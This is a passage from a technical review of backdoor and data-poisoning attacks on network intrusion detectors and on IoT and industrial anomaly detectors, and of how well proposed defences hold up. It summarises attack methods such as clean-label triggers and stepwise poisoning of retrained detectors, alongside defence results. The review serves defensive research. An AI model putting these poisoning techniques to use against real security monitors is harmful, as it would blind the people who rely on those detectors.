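The analyst's judgement matters because a model can depend strangely on one field without having been attacked. Bachl and colleagues found that a model's decisions can depend on the average TTL because harmless and malicious traffic in the benchmarks had different TTLs. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a backdoor from an accidental dependence like this. An attacker could exploit either, so both may be worth removing.

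### Cutting the paths

An active path is a chain of weights that connects an input to the output through neurons that are active for a given flow. Høyheim and colleagues count the paths that each group uses more than 50 times. They then zero the weights that connect the suspect field to the first hidden layer along the smaller group's paths, which needs no retraining. The table shows the percentage of flows the model classified correctly, including in a test where the trigger also set the lowest TTL to 61.

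| Trigger and type of flow | Before repair, no trigger | Before repair, trigger | After repair, no trigger | After repair, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One field, malicious | 91.34 | 5.19 | 90.91 | 90.91 |
| One field, harmless | 99.48 | 99.98 | 99.50 | 98.90 |
| Two fields, malicious | 90.91 | 0.00 | 90.91 | 90.48 |
| Two fields, harmless | 99.57 | 99.99 | 99.71 | 99.96 |

After the one-field repair, the model still missed 9.09% of malicious flows with or without the trigger, so the backdoor no longer gave the attacker any advantage. The repair only slightly reduced detection of malicious flows without the trigger, from 91.34% to 90.91%. The test may have been small, though, because all the percentages for malicious flows fit a sample of 231. In that case, the drop amounts to one flow.

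The two-field trigger was harder to isolate. About 12% of the triggered flows ended up in the larger group, compared with 0.1% in the one-field test, and the differences in contributions were smaller. Høyheim and colleagues suggest that triggers spread over several fields may weaken the method.

A much simpler check might have caught both triggers. In the clustering results for the two-field test, the counts for the highest and lowest TTL match exactly at 62, 63 and 64, which suggests that the two values were equal in every unmodified flow. The triggers made them unequal, so a company could look for flows where they differ, without analysing the model, or leave TTL out of the inputs. Høyheim and colleagues do not compare their method with either option. They acknowledge other limits: they used one simulated dataset and planted the backdoors themselves, the method requires ReLU or similar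 neurons, and the defender must have data that contain the trigger.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

An attacker who cannot change labels can use a clean-label attack, which adds the trigger only to harmless examples and leaves their labels correct. The model learns to associate the trigger with harmless traffic, and the attacker later adds it to malicious traffic.

Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, argue that most image defences rely on things a security team may not have. Many need a neural network's internal activations, but security products often use decision trees. Others need trusted clean data, which only experts can check. Neural Cleanse relies on comparing many possible target labels, but a detector may have only two. Selective Amnesia makes a network forget everything and then retrains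 it on trusted data. When Severi and colleagues tried it with a trusted set 5% the size of the training data, the attack success rate fell only from about 65% to about 30%.

Their own method first fits a decision tree to find the most informative features, because an effective trigger usually has to use some of them. This reduces about 1,100 network features to four. The OPTICS clustering algorithm then groups the examples labelled harmless, sometimes into more than 1,000 groups. Poisoned examples have similar trigger values, so they tend to end up together.

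The defender assumes that the largest group is clean, as are all examples labelled malicious, and trains a model on these. The model then scores every other group by its average loss, and the defender adds the 5% of groups with the lowest loss to the training data. The defender trains a new model and repeats the process until 80% of the groups are in. Poisoned groups should have a high loss, because a model that has not learned the trigger has no reason to call them harmless. (In anti-backdoor learning, a *low* loss is suspicious, but there the model is already training on the poison.)

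Severi and colleagues then either discard the remaining groups or "patch" them, replacing the values of their most important features with values from the accepted data. They tested both options on CTU-13, a botnet traffic dataset, using the attacks from their 2023 paper. The table gives results in per cent for gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees. The F1 score falls when the detector misses attacks or raises false alarms.

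| Poisoning rate | ASR, no defence | ASR, discarding | F1, discarding | ASR, patching | F1, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.70 | 0.00 | 85.93 | 0.00 | 90.61 |
| 0.5 | 85.80 | 6.45 | 94.84 | 10.95 | 93.19 |
| 1 | 88.45 | 0.15 | 95.43 | 9.75 | 93.37 |
| 2 | 85.75 | 0.00 | 87.13 | 9.30 | 92.64 |
| 5 | 79.90 | 0.00 | 96.50 | 10.95 | 95.27 |

These ASRs count only attacks that a clean model would have caught, so ordinary misses do not inflate them. Discarding stopped the backdoor almost completely, but F1 fell to about 86% in the worst case. A gentler version treats a group as suspicious only if its loss drops unusually far once the model trains on it. This version kept F1 near 97% but left ASR between 30% and 53% at all but the lowest poisoning rate.

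Performance suffered far more with a neural network. With the same 80% cut-off, F1 was only 46 to 65%, and the model raised false alarms on 0.8 to 1.6% of harmless examples. A company with a million harmless examples a day would get 8,000 to 16,000 false alarms, compared with 200 to 2,100 for gradient boosting. Between 11 and 32% of the poison also got through.

Stealthier triggers, generated to resemble normal traffic, were also harder to filter. With gradient boosting, 31 to 65% of that poison stayed in the training data. Even without a defence, these triggers were weaker, with an attack success rate of 30 to 62%.

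Severi and colleagues also tested the method on EMBER, a collection of Windows program files. Discarding reduced ASR from 25–99% to 6–21%, with an F1 of 98%. Patching sometimes increased ASR, for example from 59% to 68% at a poisoning rate of 2%.

### What carries over from images

Both defences keep the idea behind activation clustering, that poisoned examples resemble one another in some way the defender can measure. Høyheim and colleagues replace the activations with contributions, which an analyst can trace to a named field. Severi and colleagues cluster the input features themselves, so their method also works for decision trees. The two make different demands on the defender:

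| | Høyheim and colleagues | Severi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | A ReLU network whose weights the defender can edit | None; the defender trains new models of any type |
| Data | Any data that include triggered flows | The full training set |
| Trusted clean data | Not needed | Not needed, but the largest group and all malicious examples must be clean |
| Analyst's judgement | Needed | Not needed |

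Neural Cleanse's method of searching for the trigger needed more adaptation, because even clean detectors are very sensitive to small changes in some fields. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) searched one field at a time. In one test, the true trigger field ranked only 21st, but it ranked first when they compared the model with another trained on a small set of trusted data.

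Spelter and colleagues then pruned the neurons that responded most to the trigger and fine-tuned the model on clean data. ASR usually fell to between 1 and 3%, but it was still 26% at one poisoning level. Bachl and colleagues had mostly pruned the neurons that were least active on clean traffic. Pruning may have worked better for Spelter and colleagues because they knew the trigger beforehand, though the two studies also used different data and triggers.

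### If the detector were retrained every week

None of these experiments used a detector that keeps learning. Ariffin and colleagues planted a backdoor in such a detector but didn't test a defence. The effect of weekly retraining on these methods can therefore only be inferred, but network traffic does drift. Koumar and colleagues recorded 995 days of traffic on a Czech academic network and found that the average TTL shifted slowly over the years. In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) found that weekly retraining almost eliminated the loss of accuracy in a model that identifies IoT devices, but it required about 33,000 new labels a week.

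If a change of route made harmless flows start arriving with a TTL of 66, they might form a new group that differs from the largest one mainly in TTL, as the backdoored flows did. The analyst would need to check whether malicious flows on the same route also have a TTL of 66 and still raise alarms. Such checks could become frequent. Azizi and colleagues' drift detector flags any flow with an unusual value in at least one field, and in the first six months it flagged an average of 29% of the flows that the model had classified correctly.

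If a TTL of 66 were already the trigger, the backdoor would become harder to remove without harming normal performance. Bachl and colleagues saw something similar when they pruned decision trees. The backdoor almost disappeared on UNSW-NB15, where harmless flows hardly ever had a varying TTL, but about 30% of its effect remained on CIC-IDS-2017, where more of them did. But drift could also weaken the backdoor, because malicious flows on the new route would have a TTL of 66 too, and correctly labelled ones would train the detector to ignore that value.

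A week's data may also contain too little poison for the path count to work. In Spelter and colleagues' experiments, poisoning 0.005% of the data was enough for an ASR of 100%. In a week with a million flows, that is 50 flows, too few for any path to pass the threshold of more than 50 uses. Leftover poison could also undo a successful repair at the next update. Holding the repaired weights at zero would prevent this, but the detector could then learn less from legitimate changes in TTL.

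The main danger with Severi and colleagues' method is that it may mistake new harmless traffic for poison. About a quarter of the addresses in Koumar and colleagues' data first appeared in late November 2023, after a change to the universities' shared Wi-Fi. If that traffic formed groups unlike the largest one, the defender might discard it, and the detector would not learn that it was harmless. Starting each week's scoring from the data accepted the week before would make gradual changes look familiar, but it would do the same for poison similar to any already accepted.

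## Studies of IoT and industrial models that keep learning

The detector with weekly retraining was hypothetical, but researchers have built IoT and industrial detectors that learn continually. Most security studies of such detectors show how to attack them. The few studies of defences test them against poisoning without a trigger, so they give only indirect evidence about backdoors.

### How the detectors get their updates

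According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026), many operators build or periodically update their anomaly detectors using logs from a historian, a server that records a plant's readings. Staff can inspect these logs before training, but they can also contaminate them by accident. For example, if someone records the wrong time for an attack, some of the attack readings end up among the "normal" data.

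Other detectors retrain on live data. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, study one that adds recent readings to its training data only if they raised no alarm. They reason that drift is gradual, so a sudden change probably isn't drift. An attacker must therefore change the readings in small steps.

The timing of updates varies too. Ur Rehman and colleagues updated their medical-device detector at fixed intervals, and suggest letting a drift detector decide when to update instead. An attacker who could imitate drift might then choose when the model updates.

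Some newer systems choose their training data in ways that an attacker might exploit. In *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, Hu, Poskitt and colleagues attack their own plant, then update the detector on the readings it got wrong and some stored examples. They aim to catch new attacks on the plant, not tampering with the training data. If an outsider inserted an attack reading labelled "normal", a good detector would classify it as an attack, and the system would treat this as an error and select the reading for training. In *CITADEL*, Li, Gungor and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for labelled attacks by training on harmless IoT traffic alone, which helps only if the traffic really is harmless.

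### A backdoor in a traffic detector

Salish and Kuniyilh planted a backdoor in a detector that used synaptic intelligence (SI). Like elastic weight consolidation, SI protects important weights, but it estimates their importance during training instead of at the end. They split about a million records from the CIC-IDS-2018 benchmark into two tasks, normal traffic first and malicious traffic second.

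The attacker controls a few devices and can see the training loss on each example. A second network adds a trigger to some of the normal traffic. As with BadGCL, the attacker trains this network so that triggered records change the detector's important weights in much the same way as clean records. The attack is also clean-label, because the triggered training traffic really is normal.

On clean data, the detector's F1 score was 0.94 without a backdoor and between 0.87 and 0.93 with one. The backdoored detector's score was lowest with 5% poison and rose as the attacker added more. At 20%, the paper's table gives 0.93 and its text gives 0.91. Salish and Kuniyilh credit the trigger's design with preserving performance, but that does not explain why less poison would do more harm. They report one score per poisoning rate and no measure of variation, so the trend may be due to chance.

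When the malicious test traffic carried the trigger, F1 was about 0.7 at 20% poison. This is not an ASR, and it is hard to convert into one. If the score describes only the malicious class and the detector raised no false alarms, the share of attacks it caught was

$$\frac{F_1}{2-F_1} = \frac{0.7}{1.3} \approx 54\%$$

so it missed 46%. But many researchers average F1 over the classes, weighted by their size. If 80% of the test traffic were harmless, a detector that missed *every* attack would have a weighted F1 of 0.71. The true ASR could therefore be below half or close to 100%.

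Salish and Kuniyilh also do not test the triggered traffic on a clean detector. Their trigger comes from a network trained to reconstruct normal records, so the trigger might make malicious traffic look normal to any detector. An early version of Nguyen and colleagues' image trigger had a similar problem.

A poisoning rate of 20% is also high for an attacker who controls a few devices. Spelter and colleagues planted a backdoor in a traffic detector that was trained once, by altering as little as 0.001% of its training data. The data came from a network of 420 machines and 30 servers, with no physical sensors. Salish and Kuniyilh do not check whether real packets could produce the altered records.

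The experiment gives little evidence about whether the backdoor persists, because it used only two tasks and the backdoor had to survive at most one round of later training. It also did not compare the backdoor with an ordinary trigger, or the detector with one that did not use SI. Salish and Kuniyilh argue that a replay buffer would keep retraining the backdoor, which is plausible given the image experiments, but their detector had no buffer.

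They also write that existing defences for continual learning are limited to one domain, but cite only one defence, Umer and Polikar's decoy pattern. One citation is weak support for a claim about the whole field, and they did not test the decoy on network traffic.

### Untested proposals for contrastive learning

Tim and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, consider detectors that learn mostly without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar examples similar internal features and to push the features of different examples apart. In the continual version, the network minimises

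$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}(D_t \cup M) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

$D_t$ is the new data, $M$ is the replay buffer, and the last term penalises changes in how the network relates examples to one another. Tim and Kuniyilh argue that if triggered examples come to resemble the target class, both terms will preserve the resemblance. Replacing the final classifier would still leave the backdoor in the features underneath.

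They promise in their abstract to evaluate defences, but they ran no experiments. They rate the danger from replay as absent in models trained once, present in continual learning and "strong" in contrastive continual learning. They support these ratings, and everything they write about defences, with argument alone. The defences they discuss include checking the replay buffer for outliers, penalising tight groups of features, periodically resetting part of the network, and comparing sensors with one another.

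One useful argument is that a small buffer may hold too few poisoned examples for clustering to find, which fits the calculation for k-means on digits. The claim that a small buffer gives poison more influence is only partly right. If 1% of the data is poisoned and the system fills a 50-example buffer at random, there is about a 60% chance ($0.99^{50}$) that the buffer contains no poison, but each poisoned example that gets in makes up 2% of the buffer. The average poisoned share is still 1%, so a small buffer makes the outcome less predictable but not worse on average. A small buffer does help an attacker who can write to it directly, because filling it takes less work.

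Tim and Kuniyilh acknowledge that nobody has a formal account of when such backdoors fade.

### Poisoning without a trigger

Research on industrial detectors that retrain on live data began with a simpler attack that uses no trigger. In Kravchik and Shabtai's experiments, the attacker gradually teaches the detector to accept one particular false reading as normal, such as a low water level that makes the controller overfill a tank. For the pump monitor, this would mean teaching it to accept the vibration of a failing bearing whether or not the ripple is present. Testing the monitor on recordings of known faults could reveal this damage but would miss a backdoor.

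Their detector was a small autoencoder, a network that compresses a stretch of readings and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error means the readings do not fit the patterns the network has learned. The attacker knew everything about the detector but controlled only one sensor, and the plant's controller received the same false values as the detector.

They used recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for research, and chose ten attacks with falsified sensor readings. At full strength, the poisoning failed for all ten. When they made the false readings less extreme, four attacks got through, one of them without any poisoning because its error was already below the alarm threshold. Halving the threshold stopped that attack, and adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three.

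Kravchik and Shabtai credit the laws of physics. Suppose a tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, with 0.5 cubic metres of water flowing in every minute and 0.3 flowing out. The level must rise by

$$\frac{0.5-0.3}{2} = 0.1 \text{ metres per minute}$$

If the level sensor falsely shows a fall while the flow sensors read correctly, the readings contradict one another. To accept them as normal, the detector would have to unlearn a rule that holds in all its normal data, and it would then raise false alarms on that data. The researchers suggest that the network's small size also helped, because it had few spare weights for learning anything extra.

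This protection depends on how closely the falsified sensor's readings are related to those of the other sensors. A pump's bearing can start to fail while its pressure and flow stay normal, so those two channels might do little to expose a false vibration reading. A trigger could also weaken the protection, because the detector can keep the rule for ordinary readings and learn an exception for triggered ones. The poison then no longer contradicts the normal data. A small autoencoder may not have the capacity to learn the exception, but Kravchik and Shabtai's experiments do not test this.

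### When the poisoning worked

A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) reached a different conclusion in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They successfully poisoned the same kind of detector for most of seven SWaT attacks, using two methods. Interpolation moves the false readings towards the final attack in steps as large as the detector will tolerate. Back-gradient optimisation calculates which poison will most reduce the detector's error on the attack. The table shows the results for different window lengths, with up to 300 attempts to find suitable poison.

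| Readings per window | Attacks hidden by interpolation | Attacks hidden by back-gradient | Poisoned sequences needed for attack 33 (interpolation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 11 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 19 |

Attacks 33 and 36 both falsify the level of the first tank. In 2020, a model with four sensors resisted poisoning for both attacks. In 2021, a model with the same sensors and the same window length of two accepted both attacks after one or two poisoned sequences. Including related sensors in a model is therefore not enough by itself to prevent poisoning.

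The studies differed in several ways, so it is unclear which one caused their results to differ. The 2020 experiments used the recorded attacks, some of which went far outside a sensor's normal range. The later experiments simulated attacks by altering normal recordings, with changes no larger than that range. The network and its training also differed.

Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences, which makes this one of the few studies to test any defence on an industrial detector that keeps retraining. Their detector raises an alarm when

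$$\min_k\,\max_j\,\lvert \hat{y}_{k,j}-y_{k,j}\rvert > \tau$$

where $y_{k,j}$ is the reading of sensor $j$ at time $k$, $\hat{y}_{k,j}$ is the reconstruction and $\tau$ is the threshold. The largest error across the sensors must exceed the threshold at every moment in the detection period. Lowering $\tau$ from 0.2 to 0.1 forced the attacker to use more poison and made some attacks impossible. On SWaT, the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without false alarms, though a plant with noisier sensors might have less room.

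Longer windows also increased the amount of poisoned data needed, and lowered the average F1 for detecting attacks only from 0.846 to 0.824. But they slowed most of the attacks without stopping them, as the table shows. The third defence ran two detectors side by side, one with windows of 2 readings and one with 22. Kravchik and colleagues tried it only on artificial wave signals. For the larger of two attacks, the attacker needed eight poisoned sequences against the first detector alone, five against the second and 62 against both. Those 62 sequences were more than six times as long as the original training data, but the attack still succeeded.

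The network's design set a firmer limit on poisoning. Its outputs could not exceed 1, while normal readings lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2, a reading that stays above 1.2 must raise an alarm, however much poison the detector has learned. This limit does not help against the many attacks that stay within the normal range.

Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, extended the work to two water-distribution datasets, one simulated and one from a testbed. The poisoning succeeded in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset, method and window length. They then tested poisoned data designed for an autoencoder on a convolutional network. In all 70 settings, it failed to hide the attack, although it reduced the convolutional network's error by about as much as the autoencoder's. An attacker who wrongly guesses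 the detector's design may therefore fail by a fairly small margin.

They also point out that a working plant reacts to false readings in ways a recording cannot. In their simulated chemical plant, one attack raised a flow reading for nearly three hours. The controller closed a valve in response, and liquid built up behind it. When the reading returned to normal, the valve opened, a downstream vessel filled too quickly and the plant shut down. Poison that approaches the final attack in steps could cause a shutdown before the detector has learned to accept that attack. Experiments on recordings may therefore make this kind of poisoning look easier than it would be in a working plant.

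### When attack data enter the archive

An attacker doesn't need to poison a model step by step if attack readings get into the training archive directly. Ozbek and colleagues added recorded attacks to the normal training data of 11 SWaT detectors. Adding 1% reduced the F1 of a nearest-neighbour detector from 0.848 to 0.335 and that of a sequence autoencoder from 0.881 to 0.440. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much simpler method that summarises the readings with a few combinations of sensors, started lower at 0.813 but never lost more than 0.045, even with 10% added.

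The collapse may be exaggerated because, for most detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random. An attack reading in the test set could therefore have been recorded within seconds of one planted in the training set, and a nearest-neighbour detector would match the two and classify the attack as normal. Even so, the model with the best score on clean data may be a poor choice for a company that cannot trust its archive. These detectors were trained only once on each archive, so the results show the possible effect of one bad refresh but not of a series.

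### Recent tests of defences

*Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) reports the closest recent test of a defence on IoT data. It used traffic from the IoTID20 benchmark and five kinds of decision-tree model that learn from a stream of examples. The attacker either gave training examples wrong labels or added random noise to their features. Neither attack used a trigger. The defence, a form of adversarial training, alters data in the same way to make an extra example for each training batch, and the model learns from both the batch and the extra example. The table gives F1 at different shares of wrong labels.

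| Model | No defence, 0% | No defence, 40% | No defence, 100% | Defence, 0% | Defence, 40% | Defence, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0.911 | 0.259 | 0.006 | 0.550 | 0.409 | 0.661 |
| Streaming random patches | 0.911 | 0.391 | 0.049 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.904 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.006 | 0.914 | 0.006 | 0.778 |
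| Adaptive random forest | 0.914 | 0.860 | 0.006 | 0.133 | 0.064 | 0.006 |

Nwokoye and colleagues highlight that the defended streaming random patches model scored 0.904 when every label was wrong. But the same model scored only 0.124 when every label was right. This is probably because the defence also flips labels. With two classes, flipping a wrong label makes it correct, so the defence would help most when the attacker has altered every label and do the most harm when there is no attack.

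Even without an attack, the undefended Hoeffding tree had probably learned nothing useful. Its accuracy was 0.942, its precision 0.888 and its F1 0.914. If 94.2% of the examples belonged to one class, a model that gave every example that label would get almost exactly these scores. Even the highlighted 0.904 is below the tree's score.

The defence clearly helped against noise in one case, raising the F1 of leveraging bagging from 0.709 to 0.921 when 40% of examples were noisy. When all examples were noisy, it made no real difference (0.933 with the defence and 0.937 without). When there was no attack, it lowered the Hoeffding tree's F1 from 0.914 to 0.769. Nwokoye and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the model and the attack, and call for a version that handles wrong labels better.

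They also checked whether a drift detector's alarms coincided with poisoned examples. When the poisoning consisted of wrong labels, they found no matches, even when every training example was poisoned. In that case any alarm during training would have been a match, so the alarms must have come from other data, such as the test set. The comparison therefore cannot show whether drift detectors respond to poisoned examples.

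Ozbek and colleagues cite two further studies of cyber-physical anomaly detectors. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2025) examine how to limit data poisoning with provable guarantees, and a 2026 study examines a stealthy backdoor attack. None of the studies described here tests a defence against a triggered backdoor on an IoT or industrial model that keeps learning.

None of the studies reports such an attack or defence in a system that a company had in everyday use. The closest to field conditions were tests on research equipment, such as the SWaT plant and the robotic arm on which Hu and colleagues carried out 300 attacks. Their detector caught 38 of the 44 attacks in its final test on the arm, but those attacks were meant to stop the machine, not to corrupt the detector's training. The real incidents the studies mention, Stuxnet's damage to Iranian centrifuges and the Industroyer attack on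 Kyiv's power grid, also targeted industrial equipment rather than a detector's training.

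## Which defence assumptions IoT and cyber-physical data break

Without a direct test on an industrial model that keeps learning, the best way to judge a defence is by what it assumes about its data. Sensor readings and network traffic break many of these assumptions. Some of the failures are tested, meaning measured on such data, others are inferred from how the defence works, and the rest are untested, with no measurement or firm argument either way.

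### Labels that recur every month

The label check that Lin and colleagues use doesn't help a pump monitor, because every month permits the same two labels. This is an inference, but it follows directly from the rule. The check doesn't help network detectors either, because although the kinds of attack change over time, the attacker wants the label "harmless", which every period permits.

Separate experts would also confine a backdoor less well, though this is again an inference. When each task has its own classes, only one expert has learned to output the target label, but in a pump monitor every expert can output "normal". If an attacker poisons the March data, the March expert learns the backdoor, and the model will use that expert whenever new readings resemble March's, perhaps a year later.

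Task boundaries in IoT data may be artificial. Tim and Kuniyilh list learning from a continuous stream without clear task boundaries as a common IoT setting. A company can divide its stream into months, but if a technician replaces a bearing on the 15th, that month contains two kinds of normal data. A defence that splits each class in two may then separate the old bearing's data from the new one's.

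### When healthy data look like poison

After the label check, Lin and colleagues split each class into two groups and distrust the tighter one, because images that share a trigger should resemble one another. In machine data, the tighter group often comes from normal, steady operation. A pump running at constant speed gives nearly the same readings minute after minute, while its start-ups vary with the temperature, the water level and how long it has been off.

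Suppose a company has 10,000 untampered windows labelled "normal", 9,500 from steady running and 500 from start-ups. If the clustering separates the two groups, the filter keeps the scattered start-up windows and marks the 9,500 steady-running windows, 95% of the class, as suspicious.

The exception for naturally divided classes does not help. It applies only if the smaller group holds more than 35% of the class, and here it holds 5%. The class must also be no larger than 1.5 times the median class size. With $N$ normal and $F$ faulty windows, the median of the two sizes is $(N+F)/2$, so the condition becomes

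$$N \le 1.5 \times \frac{N+F}{2}, \quad\text{or}\quad N \le 3F$$

The "normal" class therefore qualifies only if at least a quarter of all windows are faulty, and no company would keep a pump in service that was faulty that often.

The result would be worse if the class also contained 50 windows in which the attacker faked a failing bearing. These windows don't look like steady running, so the clustering might group them with the start-ups. The filter would then raise their share of the "normal" training data from 0.5% to 9%.

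The recovery step could restore some of the lost data. The experts classify each suspicious window, and the step readmits it if its features point in nearly the same direction as those of the predicted class. But the reference for the "normal" class is now the average start-up. If steady running lies 40 degrees away from it, the score is $1-\cos 40° = 0.23$. A threshold of 0.4 would readmit the steady windows, but a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2, which suppressed the backdoor very well on CIFAR-10, would reject nearly all of them.

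Recovery could also do harm. Many faulty windows come from a pump that is running steadily, so an expert might be trained on start-ups labelled "normal" and steady running labelled "faulty", and could learn that steady running *is* the fault. The recovery step might then return thousands of healthy windows labelled "faulty", which could pass the direction test because their pressure and flow resemble those of faulty windows. An expert from an earlier month could prevent this if it had learned steady running properly, but somebody would have to train it without the filter, on trusted data.

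This is all inference, but it would be easy to check by running the filter on clean pump recordings and counting what it discards. The company could also use the pump's on/off signal to split start-ups from steady running, then cluster each group separately.

Discarding the smaller group instead would cause a different error. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which deals with medical images, does this whenever the smaller group holds at most 35% of a class. On the pump data, this rule would discard only 5% of the windows, but these would include every start-up, so the monitor might raise a false alarm each time the pump started.

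Only *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) tests clustering directly on sensor data. It reports that clean and triggered examples with the target label did not form distinct clusters. But it first compressed the activations with t-SNE, a visualisation method that distorts distances, so another version of the defence might do better. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) uses the same steps on IoT network traffic and treats two distinct clusters among flows classified as harmless as strong evidence of a backdoor, but data from a healthy pump with two operating modes could also form two clusters.

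The method of Høyheim and colleagues relies on a different kind of similarity, in which the trigger's features contribute about equally in every triggered example. A fixed packet value meets this condition, but a ripple may not, because its height at the tenth second of a window depends on where in the ripple's cycle the window began. Converting each window to frequencies first would probably fix this, though that is also an inference.

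### A visible decoy in a vibration signal

Umer and Polikar's decoy is a clearly visible pattern meant to overpower a faint trigger. "Visible" has a fairly clear meaning for images. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) describes a perceptible pattern as an innocent-looking object in the scene, such as a tennis ball added to a photograph of a chihuahua. An imperceptible one is a small change to the pixel values. Few people look at each minute of vibration readings, so "visible" could only mean large in that data, and a large vibration is itself a sign of a fault.

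Suppose a healthy bearing vibrates at 2 mm/s and a failing one at 6 mm/s. A decoy that adds 4 mm/s every other second would make a healthy bearing look as if it were failing half the time. Training the network to call those windows "normal" would teach it something close to what the attacker wants it to learn. A decoy could instead overwrite readings, as a patch does on a photograph, but overwriting ten seconds of a one-minute window would remove a sixth of the vibration data, including any brief fault in those ten seconds. If the defence also had to add its pattern to live readings, as some related methods do, it could hide a real fault.

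A decoy outside the sensor's physical range would not be confused with real faults, but the company's software might clip or delete it before training. The equivalent in a flow record might be an average packet size of 5,000 bytes in a connection with 12 packets and 8,400 bytes in total, where the true average is 700. No real connection would produce such a record, which might make it a useful decoy. But the model might instead learn to treat impossible records as a special case and keep responding to the attacker's trigger.

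The decoy has not been tested on IoT or cyber-physical data. The closest evidence comes from forecasting tests by Nguyen and colleagues, in which PDB, which also plants the defender's own pattern, performed unevenly.

### A pre-trained model for sensors

For sensor data, the equivalent of Lin and colleagues' frozen image network would be a time-series foundation model, which learns from many kinds of time series and can then work on new ones with little or no further training. These models have had mixed results on industrial data.

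In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) compared time-series foundation models with small models fitted to the data at hand. One task was to recognise windows of simulated jet-engine data from the last 30 cycles before failure. A small autoencoder fitted to 512 healthy windows reached an AUROC of 0.957, where guessing would give 0.5. MOMENT-small, a frozen foundation model, reached 0.731 by reconstructing the readings, but only about 0.64 with its internal features, which are closer to what Lin and colleagues' filter needs. On recordings of pump sounds, MOMENT-small scored 0.55 and a much simpler fitted method scored 0.69. The foundation models did better at forecasting electricity use, where one of them, TimesFM, had the lowest error on a set of 12 meters.

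Other studies are more favourable to time-series foundation models. *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2026) used frozen features from Chronos-2 to predict how much longer equipment would last. Its predictions had a lower error than those of a broad set of other methods on a dataset from Nokia. *TSFM in-context learning for time-series classification of bearing health status* (Tokic, Djukanović and colleagues, 2025) classified the condition of a bearing in a servo-press motor from its vibration by giving the foundation model labelled examples along with the new data, without retraining it.

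So a pre-trained sensor model can work well for a particular machine, but the tests do not show one that is dependable across machines. They measure how well a model recognises wear or predicts readings, and do not test whether poisoned windows would stand out in its features.

The backbone could also contain a backdoor. *BadTime* (2025) describes an earlier attack, BackTransfer, that planted triangular-wave triggers in pre-trained time-series classifiers and still worked on the tasks people later used them for. Freezing such a model would prevent any later training from removing the backdoor.

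### Seasons, wear and slow attacks

A filter that looks for unusual data needs a baseline of normal data, and on a working machine that baseline changes. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) found that some chemical sensors at the SWaT water-treatment plant drifted by up to 18 standard deviations between a seven-day normal recording and a four-day recording with attacks. The sensors drifted because reagents ran low and probes became dirty. If a batch included a change that large, k-means would probably split the batch by date.

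Nijsse and colleagues dealt with the problem by leaving those sensors out. This is reasonable, but an attacker could then tamper with them unnoticed.

Updating the filter every month creates a different weakness. Suppose it raises an alarm when average vibration moves by more than three standard deviations from the previous month. A normal seasonal change of five standard deviations would trigger a false alarm. An attacker who moved the readings by one standard deviation a month would shift them by 12 in a year without triggering any. Comparing every month with the same January baseline would catch the attacker in the fourth month, but it would also keep raising false alarms in summer.

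Kravchik and colleagues tested this weakness using gradual poisoning without a trigger, on a detector that retrained on its own recent data. That backdoors can exploit it too is an inference, and a backdoor attacker may not need to poison the data gradually. If 0.1% of windows contain a trigger and each lies ten standard deviations from normal, the monthly average moves by only 0.01 standard deviations. Drift can also hinder the attacker. Kravchik and colleagues consider very long poisoning campaigns impractical because ordinary changes in the plant would make the poison ineffective.

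### Who certifies clean data?

Fine-tuning, NAD and PDB all need some data that the defender knows is clean. By inspecting the pump, an engineer can confirm that it was healthy, but not that the sensor reported its vibration correctly. The pump attack pairs a false reading with an accurate "normal" label.

Waiting for signs of an intrusion before trusting data takes too long. Ransomware groups spent an average of 42 days inside industrial networks in 2025, according to figures from the industrial security company Dragos that Nijsse and colleagues cite. A company that waited that long could not use its January data until mid-March. Even then the data might be unsafe, because 42 days is an average and an attacker planting a backdoor has more reason to stay hidden than one about to demand a ransom.

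Collecting data with a second sensor would be quicker. In the forecasting experiments, fine-tuning used 5% of the training windows. For 10,000 one-minute windows, that is 500 minutes of data, which a technician with a trusted portable sensor could collect in a little over eight hours. But a healthy pump would supply only "normal" windows, and fine-tuning on those alone could teach the network to classify everything as normal. The company would therefore also need trusted recordings of faults, perhaps from a test rig.

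That companies will struggle to certify clean examples every month is inferred.

### Memory and computing power

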